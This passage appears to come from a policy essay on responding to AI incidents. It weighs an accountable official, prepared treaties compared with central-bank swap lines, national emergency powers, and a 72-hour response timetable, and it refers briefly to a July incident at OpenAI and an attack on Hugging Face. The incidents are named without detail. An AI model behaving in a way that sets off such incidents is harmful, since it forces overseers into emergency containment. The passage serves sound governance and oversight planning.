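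Making one official accountable is the best part of the proposal, since it keeps each member from assuming that another will act. Regular meetings would also help with patterns that develop slowly. A weekly council might have asked whether other labs had seen anything like OpenAI's early signs of trouble, though OpenAI's representative might not have known enough to mention them. The official would still have no new power to order a private lab to stop.

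Asking every week for the most dangerous explanation will produce many frightening stories that turn out to be false. Members should give each one a probability and check the old ones regularly, or they will gradually stop taking such stories seriously. Classification could also prevent a victim, a small lab or a foreign government from reading an assessment they need to act on, so each assessment should come with a short unclassified request for the actions needed.

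### Agreements waiting in a drawer

Chatham House recommends that governments draft crisis agreements before they need them. Governments would settle the scope, main duties and language, and include sections that negotiators could add or remove to suit the crisis. They would rely on existing institutions to enforce the agreements where possible. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until the agreement came into force.

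Its main example is an amendment to the ozone treaty that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. The United States had led work on a draft years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016. The draft saved time once governments were ready to agree, but they were amending a treaty that already worked, and they were not in an emergency. Kigali is weak evidence that a government would sign a prepared AI treaty within days of a disaster that it might blame on another signatory.

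Central banks provide a closer precedent. In 2013 six central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, made their arrangements for lending one another currency permanent. During the market panic of March 2020, the banks jointly announced better terms and were lending large sums within days. They had already signed the contracts, and each bank had the legal authority to act and knew whom to call. A dormant AI agreement that still needed signatures and new laws during a crisis would have none of these advantages.

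Governments could therefore begin with arrangements their agencies can already carry out. AI safety institutes could sign agreements to share transcripts and exchange experts. Chatham House suggests using the institutes' network as a base for rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. It also wants national emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, such as the power to obtain data quickly or impose temporary restrictions. Courts and public scrutiny would guard against abuse. Governments could coordinate a restriction across borders much more easily if each had the power to impose it at home.

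### The first 72 hours

A plan for the first three days would put these pieces in order. One version, which its author put forward for criticism, divides the work like this:

| Hours after discovery | Main work | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Save logs and model versions, restrict access, pause the affected use where possible | The lab |
| 6–24 | Test competing explanations and record how confident investigators are in each | The lab, with an independent evaluator |
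| 24–48 | Decide whether to restrict the model and whether to warn other labs and governments | Officials, with technical advice |
| 48–72 | Tell the public what has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect the next update | Officials and the lab |

The plan's main strength is that the lab doesn't certify its own explanation. An evaluator might have questioned the July claims that Anthropic later withdrew. The plan also keeps disagreements in the report to officials, who might otherwise receive a confident summary of uncertain evidence.

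OpenAI came close to this timetable in July, when it disclosed the incident two days after its alert, but METR and Redwood Research did not report until late August. An evaluator can start within a day only if the lab has already agreed what the evaluator may see, given it secure access and settled who pays.

The plan sends some warnings too late. The lab should warn owners of affected systems within the first six hours if it knows who they are. Other labs should get a request on the first day to search their logs. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a decision on the second day could have come after most of the damage was done. If the lab pauses the affected use at once, officials meeting on the second day can decide whether to extend the pause or let it expire.
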